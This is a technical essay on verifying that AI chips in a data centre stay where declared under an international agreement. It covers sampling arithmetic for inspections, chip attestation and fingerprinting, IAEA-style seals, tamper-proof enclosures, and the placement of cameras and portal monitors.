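Raising the detection probability takes relatively few extra checks. If 1,000 chips are missing, 301 checks give a 95% chance of detection and 462 give 99%. A lower probability may also be acceptable. The IAEA glossary's example of a verification plan for fresh reactor fuel has a 50% chance of detecting missing items, which would take only 70 checks here. Even a 50% chance of detection would be poor odds for someone who planned to steal chips every year.

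*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre capable of frontier training needs so many chips. The table supports this for losses in the hundreds or thousands, but not for the draft treaty's limit. To have a 90% chance of noticing eight missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 25,200, a quarter of the chips in the building.

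Baker multiplies the sample size by *F*, the number of rounds of checks per year. Repeating the 231 checks every two months would mean 1,386 a year. The inspectorate needs far fewer if the threshold is 1,000 chip-years, because 6,000 chips would have to be missing for two months to reach it. Detecting a loss of that size takes only 38 checks, so six rounds a year need 228 in total. Together, those six rounds also have about a 90% chance of finding 1,000 chips that were missing all year. Spreading the same number of checks over the year is therefore better than doing them all at once, provided the operator can't predict the dates and bring the chips back for each round, so Baker recommends random timing and short notice.

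### Chips, trays or racks

The 231 chips in the sample would be spread across about 213 of the 1,400 racks. Counting every chip in a few racks would be more convenient, but the result would depend on how the thief took the chips.

Suppose the thief took one chip from each of 1,000 racks, leaving 400 of the 1,400 racks complete. The chance that two randomly chosen racks are both complete is 400/1,400 × 399/1,399, or about 8%, so fully counting two racks would reveal the theft about 92% of the time. If the thief instead took 14 whole racks, or 1,008 chips, the same two-rack count would reveal the theft only 2% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would require checking about 230 racks by the simple formula, or 212 by the exact one.

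Inspectors walking down the aisle would notice 14 gaps in the rows. The second case matters when something has filled the gaps. The IAEA lists dummy items among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. If the whole rack is a dummy, one properly checked chip is enough to expose it, so inspectors can check 230 racks without counting all 16,560 chips in them.

An operator who knows that inspectors always count two full racks will take whole racks. Drawing individual chips at random from the entire list avoids this problem, because the chance of detection doesn't depend on which chips were taken. Drawing whole trays would be a sensible compromise, since an inspector who has pulled out a tray may as well check all four chips in it. In the worst case, where the operator took 250 complete trays, checking 231 random trays still gives a 90% chance of detection. If the operator took one chip from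 each of 1,000 trays, checking 57 trays would give the same chance.

Spares and faulty chips need their own sample. The IAEA divides an inventory into groups of similar items, called strata, and plans the sampling for each group. If a storeroom held 500 spare chips, they would make up about 0.5% of the list, and a sample of 231 drawn from the whole building would include only one or two of them. Boxed chips are also the easiest to carry away, and their absence is the least likely to be noticed.

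### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas assume that nothing moves between sites during the check. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection as a concealment method, and chips are much easier to move than fuel. If inspectors visit ten sites linked by road one after another, the same lorry-load of chips could fill the gaps at each. A register that assigns every serial number to one site makes this harder, since the borrowed chips would carry the wrong numbers. The inspectorate could also freeze movements at all ten sites at once.

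Spreading the theft over several sites does not by itself help the thief. If ten sites the size of the example each lose 100 chips, 231 checks at any one site have only about a 20% chance of finding that a chip is missing. If inspectors make 231 checks at each of the ten sites, the chance that at least one inspection finds a missing chip is about 90%.

Inspectors also have to recognise a substitute chip whenever they check one. If they did so only half the time, they would need about 460 checks instead of 231, and if they never did, no sample would be large enough.

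Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. If nothing has been stolen but 100 entries on the list are wrong because technicians forgot to record a swap, a sample of 231 has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them. An inspectorate that treated every discrepancy as a violation would soon lose the operator's cooperation. It could agree to overlook a single unexplained absence, but it would then need about 390 checks to keep a 90% chance of finding at least two when 1,000 chips are missing. Investigating each discrepancy is probably better, because the absences that matter are those the operator can't explain.

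A sample drawn from the operator's list can't reveal chips that the operator never declared. Inspectors would have to look for those separately.

### Is it the right chip?

The quickest identity check is to read the serial number on the label. This needs no power or software and works on a boxed spare, but anyone can print a label. The 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that inspectors saw replicas instead of real servers (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one of the three defendants had pleaded guilty and that the company's co-founder denied the charges.

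Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the credentials of the people who meet them, check labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. They treat serial numbers as a screening step and suggest confirming a chip's identity by attestation, in which the powered-on chip signs a fresh challenge with its secret key.

Attestation is so quick that inspectors don't need to sample running chips. They could challenge all 100,800 in an afternoon and keep the physical sample for spares, for chips that fail to respond and for testing whether the responses can be trusted. That last test is needed because a correct signature doesn't show where the chip is. A machine in the declared rack could forward the challenge to the real chip in another building and relay the reply. During a visit, inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the tray from the network and querying it through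 their own cable.

A thief who extracted the key would not need the real chip. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its chips' security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which an operator has for years. Extracting keys takes specialised laboratory equipment. That might deter a smuggler but is unlikely to stop a state, which is the most likely opponent under a treaty.

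Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the many processing units inside a GPU race to increment a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip, and the program records this order as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling a chip. The inspectorate would later request the fingerprint for a seed it had not used before, so that the operator couldn't replay an old answer.

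The test used 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs for each, at about 2.9 seconds a run. A single new run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%.

These results are promising for a first attempt, but they fall far short of what a data hall needs. An error rate of 1.2% across 100,800 chips would produce about 1,200 false mismatches, more than the 1,000 missing chips the inspectors were looking for. Even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%. An inspector's task is easier in one respect, because the inspector only has to check whether a chip matches its own record, not find the best match among thousands. More runs per chip would also help. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel,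 or that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip well enough to fake its fingerprint.

With random return requests, the inspectorate checks chips without visiting their owners. It picks serial numbers from a central register and tells the owners to send in those chips at short notice. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine it and send it back. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would trigger an investigation. The regulator could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. The scheme might begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

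The advantage is that experts can take their time examining the chip, with better equipment than an inspector can carry into a data hall. But embassy staff would have to recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number, and few embassies have anyone who can. The 48-hour deadline is also too long to verify custody. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country, but it could have spent the previous month in an undeclared building nearby.

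Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, which replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example facility would replace about 450 chips a year. Calling in 231 more would increase that number by about half, and calling in 2,320 more would raise it to about six times the usual level. Several chips share a circuit board in the example's racks, so returning one would also mean returning the others on its board. Returns therefore suit a light national programme better than the full sample at a single site.

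For a treaty, the most dependable approach at present would be to require attestation from every running chip and have inspectors physically check a random sample, querying each sampled chip directly and sending a few to a laboratory for examination. Fingerprints could later replace or support the keys. Inspectors could use the same checks to recount the chips after a break in the record.

### What the checks would cost

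In 2023, Baker estimated the burden of inspecting the world's AI chips, using a deliberately high assumption of 2.5 billion chips. For a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives 580,000 checks a year if the violation involves 10,000 chips and 58,000 if it involves 100,000. Baker compared this with the roughly 140,000 items that IAEA inspectors might examine in a year, a figure based on a guess of 250 items per inventory. Baker concluded that, relative to the size of the world economy, chip inspections would be less than ten times as burdensome as the IAEA's, but called these estimates extremely rough approximations.

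The actual stock is far smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from the research group Epoch AI. That total is based on 2025 data, so there are more chips today, but it is less than a hundredth of Baker's assumption.

| Chips that make a serious violation | Checks a year, 2.5 billion chips | Checks a year, 20.2 million chips |
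|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | about 460 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | about 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | about 46,500 |
| 100 | 58 million | about 465,000 |

Checking chips at Baker's thresholds now looks trivial. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, and the number of checks rises as the threshold falls. If 100 chips became enough for a serious violation, the world would need nearly as many checks as in Baker's most expensive case.

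The number of visits could be a tighter constraint than the number of checks. Baker compared the IAEA's roughly 2,900 inspections a year with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres. If every site were as big as the example facility, 20.2 million chips would fill about 200 sites, and visiting each one monthly would take fewer visits than the IAEA makes now. At 5,000 chips per site, there would be about 4,000 sites, and visiting each one just once a year would exceed the IAEA's total.

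Labour at one site seems manageable. If two inspectors needed half an hour for each chip, 231 checks would take about 29 inspector-days. According to an IAEA publication that Baker cites, verifying the inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or 70 to 140 inspector-days with all ten. But looking for 100 missing chips would take about 290 inspector-days.

Operators would probably care more about lost computing time. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. For a violation size of 10,000 chips, inspectors would select 0.023% of the stock each year, and the interruptions would take up about 0.006% of its computing time, however large the stock was. The loss would be 0.06% for a violation size of 1,000 chips, and it would reach the level of a nuclear plant, which Baker assumed loses two days of production a year (0.55%)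 to inspections, only for a violation size of 100 chips. These averages may understate the disruption, because taking one rack offline can stall a training run that is using thousands of others.

All these worldwide figures apply only if the chips are on a register, and for now most are not. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, but had identified the facilities housing them for only 15%. Compiling the register would probably cost much more than checking a sample of it.

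Nuclear inspectors also save work by putting off checks on sealed fuel. Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so in some years nobody opens the core. The IAEA still carries out its yearly inventory check, but if the core has stayed under seal since the previous verification, inspectors leave out the fuel inside and verify it at the next opening. An inspectorate could likewise leave a rack's 72 chips out of the count for as long as a seal showed that nobody had opened the rack.

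## How does a seal work, and where on a rack could it go?

Leaving a sealed rack out of the count makes sense only if inspectors can trust the seal. The seal must have an identity that nobody can copy, show lasting evidence if someone opens it, and let inspectors check both without taking the operator's word.

If a seal had no unique identity, an intruder could cut it off and fit another just like it. A printed serial number doesn't prevent this. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes the identity that the IAEA requires as a feature that inspectors can measure but nobody can reproduce. Designers usually use a feature formed by chance, such as the pattern of scratches on a piece of metal. A seal shows that it has been opened mainly through the wire loop that passes through the closure, so an intruder must not be able to pull the wire out of the seal and put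 it back unnoticed.

Inspectors check a seal by comparing it with a record, usually a photograph, from the day they attached it. Richter writes in *Containment and Surveillance* that the device must work without failure the whole time an inspector is away, which might be three months.

The IAEA manual counts the wire and the container, along with the seal, as parts of the sealing system. On a rack, the container is the cabinet, so a flawless seal on the front door is of little use if someone can unscrew a side panel.

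### The IAEA's seals

The oldest type of seal still in use is a copper and brass cap the size of a coin. Richter traces it to a US Internal Revenue Service seal that the IAEA was using by the autumn of 1966. Before a metal seal is used, staff in Vienna scratch the inside, add a smear of solder and photograph the result. At the facility, the inspector threads a wire through the closure and the seal and snaps the two halves together. The inspector later cuts the wire and brings the seal back, and staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph.

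The metal for one seal costs about a dollar, but examining the seal is slow and partly subjective. Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told Nuclear Engineering International that the work occupies about two IAEA staff, who touch and study each seal for anything that worries them. She said the agency uses about 18,000 seals a year, or roughly 9,000 for each examiner. Putting one metal seal on each of the example facility's 25,200 trays and replacing it yearly would therefore require nearly three more examiners. The result also arrives only after the inspector has returned from the facility, which makes it harder to meet a goal of noticing missing chips within two months.

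Inspectors can check a COBRA seal on site instead of sending it to Vienna. Its loop is made of many plastic optical fibres, and the seal's body holds their ends in a random pattern. The inspector shines light through the loop and photographs the bright dots, then repeats this on each later visit and compares the photographs. The current version also has reflective metal particles in its plastic body, which appear in the same photograph. The IAEA had about 1,000 COBRA seals in the field in 2014.

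Metal and COBRA seals can show only that someone opened them, but electronic seals also record when. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of light round a fibre loop about eight times a second and logs the date, time and duration of every opening. Inspectors can read the seal on site or from Vienna, and can reuse it. The log is reliable only if the electronics are intact, so switches and a foil of very fine wires line the housing to detect a break-in. If someone breaks in, the seal erases the secret keys it needs to produce valid data. The main batteries last two years, and an emergency battery keeps the erasing mechanism ready for about ten.

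According to the IAEA, a newer model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has begun to replace EOSS and was in eight facilities in four states by August 2025. Engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024, which would save a great deal of cabling in a data hall. However, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls for sensors that raise an alarm if the servers emit suspicious radio signals, and hundreds of transmitting seals would complicate that monitoring. Up to 32 EOSS seals can share one wired connection, so 44 connections would cover one seal on each of the 1,400 racks.

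The metal seal's replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, has no battery, and inspectors can attach it without tools. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into the parts. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a handheld reader when attaching the seal, and takes more on the next visit for comparison. According to the IAEA, the reader also records who attached or checked the seal, where and when, which inspectors used to write down by hand. The changeover began with pilot use in 2022 and was still under way in August 2025.

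The metal seal's age was another reason to replace it. It had been in service for more than 45 years, and White and colleagues point out that the longer a seal design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. Replacing it wasn't simple, because the new seal had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and the old one had become part of the culture of safeguards (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*). A Sandia researcher told Nuclear Engineering International that a COBRA seal costs about $100 and an electronic seal up to a few thousand dollars.

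Heat could be a problem for seals on racks. The IAEA asked designers for a new passive seal that could survive temperatures from −50 to 150 °C for up to three years. White and colleagues designed and tested an experimental seal, the Puck, whose contents turn black when air gets in. Pucks darkened visibly within four days at 55 and 70 °C. Even at room temperature, some looked dark enough after three or four months for an inspector to suspect tampering. The Puck is not an IAEA seal, and they traced the fault to the rubbery plugs around the wire. But the air behind a busy rack can be hot, so an inspectorate should test any seal there before ordering it in bulk.

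### Four places for the loop

Inspectors already seal cabinets that contain nuclear material, and a rack is a kind of cabinet. In the example facility, they could seal the chips or their circuit boards, the trays, the racks, or the whole room.

A loop seal would join a circuit board to the metal cooling plate above it, so that nobody could remove a chip without breaking the loop. This is the best position for detecting a swapped chip, but a thief who took the whole board would carry away the seal intact. Reading the seal would also mean pulling out the tray and interrupting its work. Adhesive seals would fit the cramped space more easily than a loop, but the IAEA uses them only for jobs of 24 hours or less.

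A tray seal could tie the tray to its slot with a loop through the handle and the rack's frame. If the loop also passed through the lid, the seal would show whether anyone had opened or removed the tray. It would not show that someone had plugged a different network cable into the front, or had wheeled out the entire rack with every tray in place.

Sealing a rack would require passing one loop through the front door, the back door and every removable panel. An EOSS loop can run for more than a kilometre, so it would be long enough. Gaps for cables and hoses would remain, and an operator could reroute a cable outside the cabinet without touching the seal. Some racks are open frames and would need doors that don't obstruct the cooling. The main drawback is that replacing one faulty chip would mean opening the seal on all 72 chips in the rack.

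Sealing a room takes the fewest devices, perhaps one on each door. An opened seal shows that someone went in, but not what they did there. Inspectors would also have to check the walls, the ceiling and the space under the floor for other ways in.

| Place | Seals in the example | What an opened seal shows | What it can miss | Chips in doubt after one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 50,400, with two chips to a board | Someone may have removed or altered a chip | Removal of the whole board | 2 |
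| Tray | 25,200 | Someone opened the tray or took it out | Changed cables, removal of the whole rack | 4 |
| Rack | 1,400 | Someone opened a door or panel | An unsealed back panel, rerouted cables | 72 |
| Room or cage | One per door | Someone went in | Entry by another route, anything done inside | All of them |

None of these positions helps if the operator made a substitution before the inspector attached the seal, so the identity checks must come first and the seal must go on immediately afterwards.

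The sampling arithmetic for chips also applies to seals. A thief who takes about 1,000 chips and opens as few closures as possible would break the seals on 14 racks, 250 trays or 500 boards, about 1% of the seals in each case. Inspectors would therefore need to check a similar number of seals for a 90% chance of finding a broken one, whether the seals are on racks (212), trays (230) or boards (231). If the seals were on rooms, inspectors would check them all.

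Sealing every tray instead of every rack makes the seals more expensive to install and slower to check in full. If a photographic check took five minutes, checking 212 rack seals would take about 18 hours, all 1,400 rack seals would take 15 working days, and all 25,200 tray seals would take more than 260 working days. Electronic seals avoid this labour because a computer can read them all daily, but at an assumed $3,000 each, they would cost $4.2 million for the racks and $76 million for the trays. If the chips cost $30,000 each, that is 0.14% and 2.5% of their value. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Rack seals would cost well under 1%, but electronic tray seals would exceed it. COBRA seals on every tray would cost only about $2.5 million.

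For running racks, passive seals on the trays therefore look like better value than electronic seals on the doors. A repair would put four chips in doubt instead of 72, and the seals would cost less. But passive seals don't record when someone opened them, and somebody has to attach a new one after every repair. About 450 chip replacements a year would mean attaching more than one new seal a day, before counting repairs for any other faults.

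Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel raises the same difficulty. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) describes shipments almost every day for several decades, each in a cask with a seal to attach, check and remove. Sending an inspector every time would be onerous for the IAEA, so the paper considers seals that the operator's own staff could handle. The IAEA already lets operators attach EOSS seals, provided an inspector verifies them before anyone removes them. Similarly, a data-centre technician could close the seal after a repair. The seal would then protect whatever the technician had put in the tray, so inspectors would still need separate evidence that the tray held the right chip.

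### Chips in storage

Chips that are switched off are much easier to seal. Every large operator has some, including spares, new stock awaiting installation and old chips awaiting sale. An agreement that limited computing power might add many more. Richter's list of equipment for nuclear plants similarly gives seals as an option for stored fuel, but lists cameras and counters for handling fuel.

Suppose the operator of the example facility agreed to take 100 racks out of service, holding 7,200 chips in 1,800 trays. The inspectors would first collect an attestation from every chip, because a chip can't produce one when it is off. They would also examine a sample by hand. Staff would then disconnect the racks and, as the inspectors watched, pack the trays into crates of 18. The crates would each get a passive seal and go into a locked cage with another seal on its door.

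On the next visit, an intact door seal and an undamaged cage would be good evidence that nobody had touched the crates. If the door seal was broken, the inspectors could still check the 100 crate seals in about a day and recount the contents of only the crates that someone had opened. A laser curtain like those in some fuel stores could replace the crate seals.

If the operator preferred to leave the racks where they were, inspectors could seal the doors and the switches that disconnect the power. The IAEA already uses seals this way, for example on a bolt that holds a crane or other equipment in place. An intact seal on the switch would show that the rack had stayed off, provided nobody had powered it by another route.

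Seals suit chips in storage better than chips in a running hall. Passive seals need no power, and some of the IAEA's bolt seals for underwater use last for decades, far longer than the chips will matter. Technicians have no good reason to open a stored crate, so a broken seal calls for an explanation. In a running hall, the operator will often have a good explanation. But storage is expensive. At $30,000 a chip, storing the 100 racks would tie up $216 million in hardware that does no work and loses value every month. An operator will accept that for spares, but for working chips only if an agreement requires it.

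### Enclosures that disable the chip

After someone opens an ordinary seal, the chip is still usable. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing one AI chip, its memory and a small secure processor that all data must pass through on the way in or out. If sensors detected tampering, the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both processors and permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

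Petrie and colleagues mainly want the secure processor to enforce rules about how people use the chip, such as a limit on the size of training runs. For custody, the greater benefit would be protecting the chip's secret key. Inspectors could trust a signed reply much more if nobody could extract the key without destroying the chip. The enclosure would not stop someone from carrying off the whole package intact and running it elsewhere.

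False alarms would also be far more expensive than they are with a seal, because the operator loses a chip when an enclosure fails, whereas inspectors only have to recheck some chips when a seal fails by accident. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, the example facility would lose about 100 chips, worth $3 million, on top of its ordinary replacements. Repairs that now involve opening the package might become impossible.

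The principle already works on a small scale, since an EOSS seal erases its keys when someone opens the housing. But that seal runs for two years on a pair of AA-size batteries, while a modern AI chip gives off around a kilowatt of heat. An enclosure around such a chip has to let out the heat and carry very fast data connections without leaving an opening for an intruder.

Opinions differ on how long that will take. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the research to last several years. They were confident that some version would work, but unsure how secure it would be. A prototype was under way for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Three months later, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.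 In a later working draft, Cankaya, who works at the same institute as Scher, thinks that full protection against a highly capable opponent is unlikely in the near future, if it ever comes, partly because nobody knows everything such an opponent can do. An agreement that had to start within months could not rely on enclosures.

### How far to trust a seal

Specialist testers have defeated many seals, including some intended for high-security use. To guard against this, the IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still asks member states for help in developing more secure containment systems and in quickly detecting breaches of unattended equipment.

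States are the hardest opponents to guard against. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the monitored installation and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably. A state could also buy or copy hundreds of seals to practise on, while a smuggler might have only one attempt.

In reply, Cankaya argues that a state cheating on an agreement wants to avoid being caught, so a single failure can ruin the plan. Suppose the state can open and restore a seal without a trace nine times out of ten. If one seal protects the whole room, the state has a 90% chance of success. To take 1,000 chips from sealed racks, it must defeat 14 seals, and if inspectors examine them all, its chance of going unnoticed falls to 23%. If each tray is sealed instead, it must defeat 250 seals, and its chance is practically zero.

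That calculation is weak because it treats each attempt as independent, when a method that works perfectly on one seal will probably work on 14 of the same design. Inspectors also lose most of the advantage if they check only a sample. If they examine 212 of the 1,400 rack seals, the chance of catching this thief is only about 19%. Nobody knows whether nine in ten is a realistic figure, either. Richter notes that inspectors can't calculate a probability of detecting diversion at facilities where they make only qualitative measurements. An inspectorate can reduce the danger of a perfect method by mixing seal designs and replacing seals often. White and colleagues call periodic replacement good practice because it gives an adversary less time to plan.

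Seals also break by accident. The IAEA says its cameras, radiation monitors and electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability in its latest reporting year, measured as failures per use. If each seal counted as one use, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one or two failures among 1,400 rack seals and about 25 among 25,200 tray seals. Technicians would accidentally break more with trolleys and cables. Cankaya argues that seals deter less if a cheat can pass off a broken one as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating each one.

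For these reasons, Cankaya's design uses seals only alongside other defences. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, while inspectors check seals and equipment at random. To steal a chip unnoticed, an intruder would have to get past the guard, avoid the cameras or have an excuse for being there, and restore the seal perfectly. Even then, the next random check could reveal that the chip was missing.

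Guards are the expensive part. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so one post at each of 200 sites the size of the example would need about 1,000 guards, nearly four times the IAEA's core group of inspectors. One guard also can't watch 1,400 racks, so sites would have to rely mostly on cameras.

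## What would cameras have to see in a data hall, and what must they not see?

A camera costs far less than a guard post, but it records only what passes in front of it, and somebody has to review the pictures. In a data hall, inspectors would want cameras to show whether anyone had removed, added or opened a tray, and whether anyone had tampered with the seals or other inspection equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras for both purposes and notes that security cameras are already standard in data centres. The operator owns those existing cameras and could edit or delete the recordings. Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors would more likely install their own.

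### From the lens to the reviewer

The IAEA's current camera, the Next Generation Surveillance System, took more than five years to develop. The agency worked on it with other inspectorates, member states and commercial suppliers, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014). The agency had repeatedly looked for a commercial camera to use instead, but according to the IAEA manual, even the closest candidates would have needed expensive changes to run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions.

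The camera's image sensor and secret keys are inside a sealed core module. The camera signs each picture close to the sensor, so a reviewer can check which camera took it and whether anyone has altered it. It also encrypts the picture so that outsiders cannot view it. The core detects tampering, and the outer housing shows signs of any attempt to open it. Inspectors can also seal the housing. Because everything sensitive is in the core, someone other than an inspector can replace the other parts without casting doubt on the pictures.

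The camera stores its pictures and can send copies to a recording unit. Batteries keep it running during power cuts. An older portable model could run for up to 100 days without mains power, and an older system with several cameras for about two days. Darkness also makes the record inconclusive, so the IAEA has a battery-powered backup lamp. An operator who normally keeps an empty hall dark would have to leave some lights on or accept infrared lamps.

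The agency takes still pictures because they use less battery power than continuous film and are easier to review. According to the IAEA, the interval between them ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. The interval should be much shorter than the fastest possible removal, and short enough to catch a moving item in at least two pictures, so that a reviewer can see which way it went. In the example facility, suppose a technician needs two minutes to disconnect a tray and slide it out, then ten seconds to carry it down the aisle. Pictures taken every 30 seconds would show the work at the rack, but they would have to be taken every five seconds to show where the tray went. A trigger, such as movement in the scene or a signal from an electronic seal, can also make a camera take pictures more often.

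Some cameras send their pictures to the IAEA over an encrypted connection, and inspectors collect pictures from the others on visits. The connected systems also send data on their condition every night, so technicians can deal with faults early. Review software decrypts the pictures, checks their signatures and picks out the pictures in which something moved. An inspector then compares these with the activities the operator reported.

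Inspectors spend a good deal of time reviewing camera footage. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes a replacement for the review software that inspectorates had used for more than two decades. The new software plays synchronised pictures from several cameras and detects motion better. Feedback from IAEA inspectors who tested it suggested that it would shorten reviews significantly.

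A chip inspectorate probably shouldn't copy the IAEA's camera exactly. Its technology dates from around 2007, and the agency expected to need new cameras from 2025 (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016, *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*). The IAEA's model also isn't on general sale, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They suggest a commercial security camera with a secure chip for its cryptographic keys, although they couldn't confirm that it stamps its footage with the time and place.

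### A picture of a closed tray

In *Surveillance and Containment Measures to Support IAEA Safeguards* (1977), the IAEA admitted that its surveillance equipment usually could not show how much nuclear material had left. Film of a shipping cask showed the cask's movements but not how many fuel elements it contained, so the agency depended on other techniques to determine the quantity.

A technician carrying a closed tray presents the same difficulty. Pictures might show that a tray left a rack at 10:40 and that a tray went into the same slot at 11:15, but not whether the first tray held four chips or none, or whether the second was the original, a genuine replacement or a dummy. Sharper pictures wouldn't help, because the lid hides the contents. A neutron detector on the cask can supply some of the missing evidence for spent fuel, but with chips someone has to open the tray or query what is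 inside.

The pictures do supply a time and, if they are clear enough, a person, neither of which a passive tray seal records.

### Watching every aisle

The 1,400 racks in the example facility could stand in 70 rows of 20. With an aisle on both sides of every row, there would be 71 aisles. A camera at each end of each aisle would make 142 cameras, about a tenth of the roughly 1,400 that the IAEA has reported worldwide. If each rack is 60 cm wide, an aisle is only 12 m long, so both cameras can see all of it. The cameras face each other, so each can record tampering with the other, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

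The racks in a data hall block the view from one aisle to the next. An open room might need fewer cameras, because one IAEA camera can record up to four fields of view and a fisheye lens covers more than 180 degrees.

This layout shows work at the racks as well as removals. Scher and Thiergart want cameras to focus on the chips so that inspectors can check that nobody is tampering with them or substituting unauthorised ones. They also want to detect changes to any agreed limits on the connections between groups of chips. Such limits would be one way to prevent large training runs. A camera at the end of an aisle might miss such a change, which could involve moving a single cable.

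At one picture a second, 142 cameras would take more than 12 million pictures a day, nearly all of them of empty aisles. If staff made three 15-minute visits a day to each of the 71 aisles, cameras that took pictures at that rate only during those 213 visits would produce about 380,000 a day. If software let a reviewer check each visit in two minutes, reviewing a day's pictures would take about seven hours. Because the hall also runs at weekends, one full-time reviewer couldn't quite keep up. For 200 sites of this size, the inspectorate would need about 265 reviewers, nearly as many as the IAEA has in its core group of inspectors.

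### Watching only the exits

Cameras could instead watch the staff doors, emergency exits, loading docks and storerooms for spare chips. The IAEA similarly puts cameras at every point through which nuclear material can pass. If the example facility had ten such places, two cameras at each would make 20.

Suppose 100 people each enter and leave twice a day, making 400 crossings, and there are also 50 deliveries, collections and visits to the stores. Reviewers would have more events to check than in the aisles, but most would show somebody with empty hands. At ten seconds for each crossing and two minutes for each of the other events, the review would take just under three hours a day.

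| | Every aisle | Exits, docks and spares stores |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 142 | 20 |
| Events a day | 213 aisle visits | 400 crossings and 50 other movements |
| Review time a day | About 7 hours | Just under 3 hours |
| What the pictures show | Work on racks, trays leaving or entering their slots | Trays and crates entering or leaving the hall or a store |
| What they miss | Contents of closed trays, items hidden in clothing, theft from the stores | Contents of closed trays, items hidden in clothing, anything done at the racks |

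If cameras covered only the exits, they would record a technician entering and leaving, but not opening a tray to try to extract a chip's key or connecting a rack to an undeclared network. Inspectors would also have to check for other ways out, as they would with a sealed room.

If an agreement only required chips to stay in the building, exit cameras would be the better value. If the agreement also prohibited tampering, inspectors would need to see the racks. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would restrict how chips are used as well as where they are kept, lists tamper-proof cameras alongside on-chip controls and in-person inspectors.

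### Checking what passes through the door

Portal monitoring adds a physical check to the exit cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought that jointly monitored portals were highly feasible and would take less than two years to set up. They cited the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which provided for continuous monitoring at the exits of certain missile factories. They also thought a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. That may be true for stopping whole racks from leaving, but cameras alone can't show what is in a closed tray.

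Weighing is the quickest way to check a tray. A tray missing a chip should weigh less than declared, although a thief could make up the difference with scrap metal. An X-ray could show whether every position held something shaped like a chip, but might not distinguish a working chip from a broken one. To tell them apart, staff would have to connect the tray to power and cooling so that an inspector could collect attestations.

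Inspectors should be able to check every tray that leaves the hall, because few will. If each of the roughly 450 chip replacements a year meant removing one tray, just over one would leave each day, and inspectors could spend even an hour examining each. A thief who disguised 250 stolen trays as repairs over a year would increase the traffic by more than half, which should be obvious from the portal's log.

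Searching people is harder, because a chip fits in a hand and an assumed 200 people leave each day. At a minute each, searching them all would take more than three hours, and staff would probably resent it. An inspectorate could search a random sample instead. If it trusted its tray seals, it could also concentrate on people who had just worked on an open tray, since taking a chip from a sealed one would break the seal.

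Some data centres may build suitable portals for their own protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for protecting advanced AI models against the most capable states. It requires interlocking doors at every entrance to the most sensitive areas, with sensors to stop one person following another through. A scanner could go between those doors.

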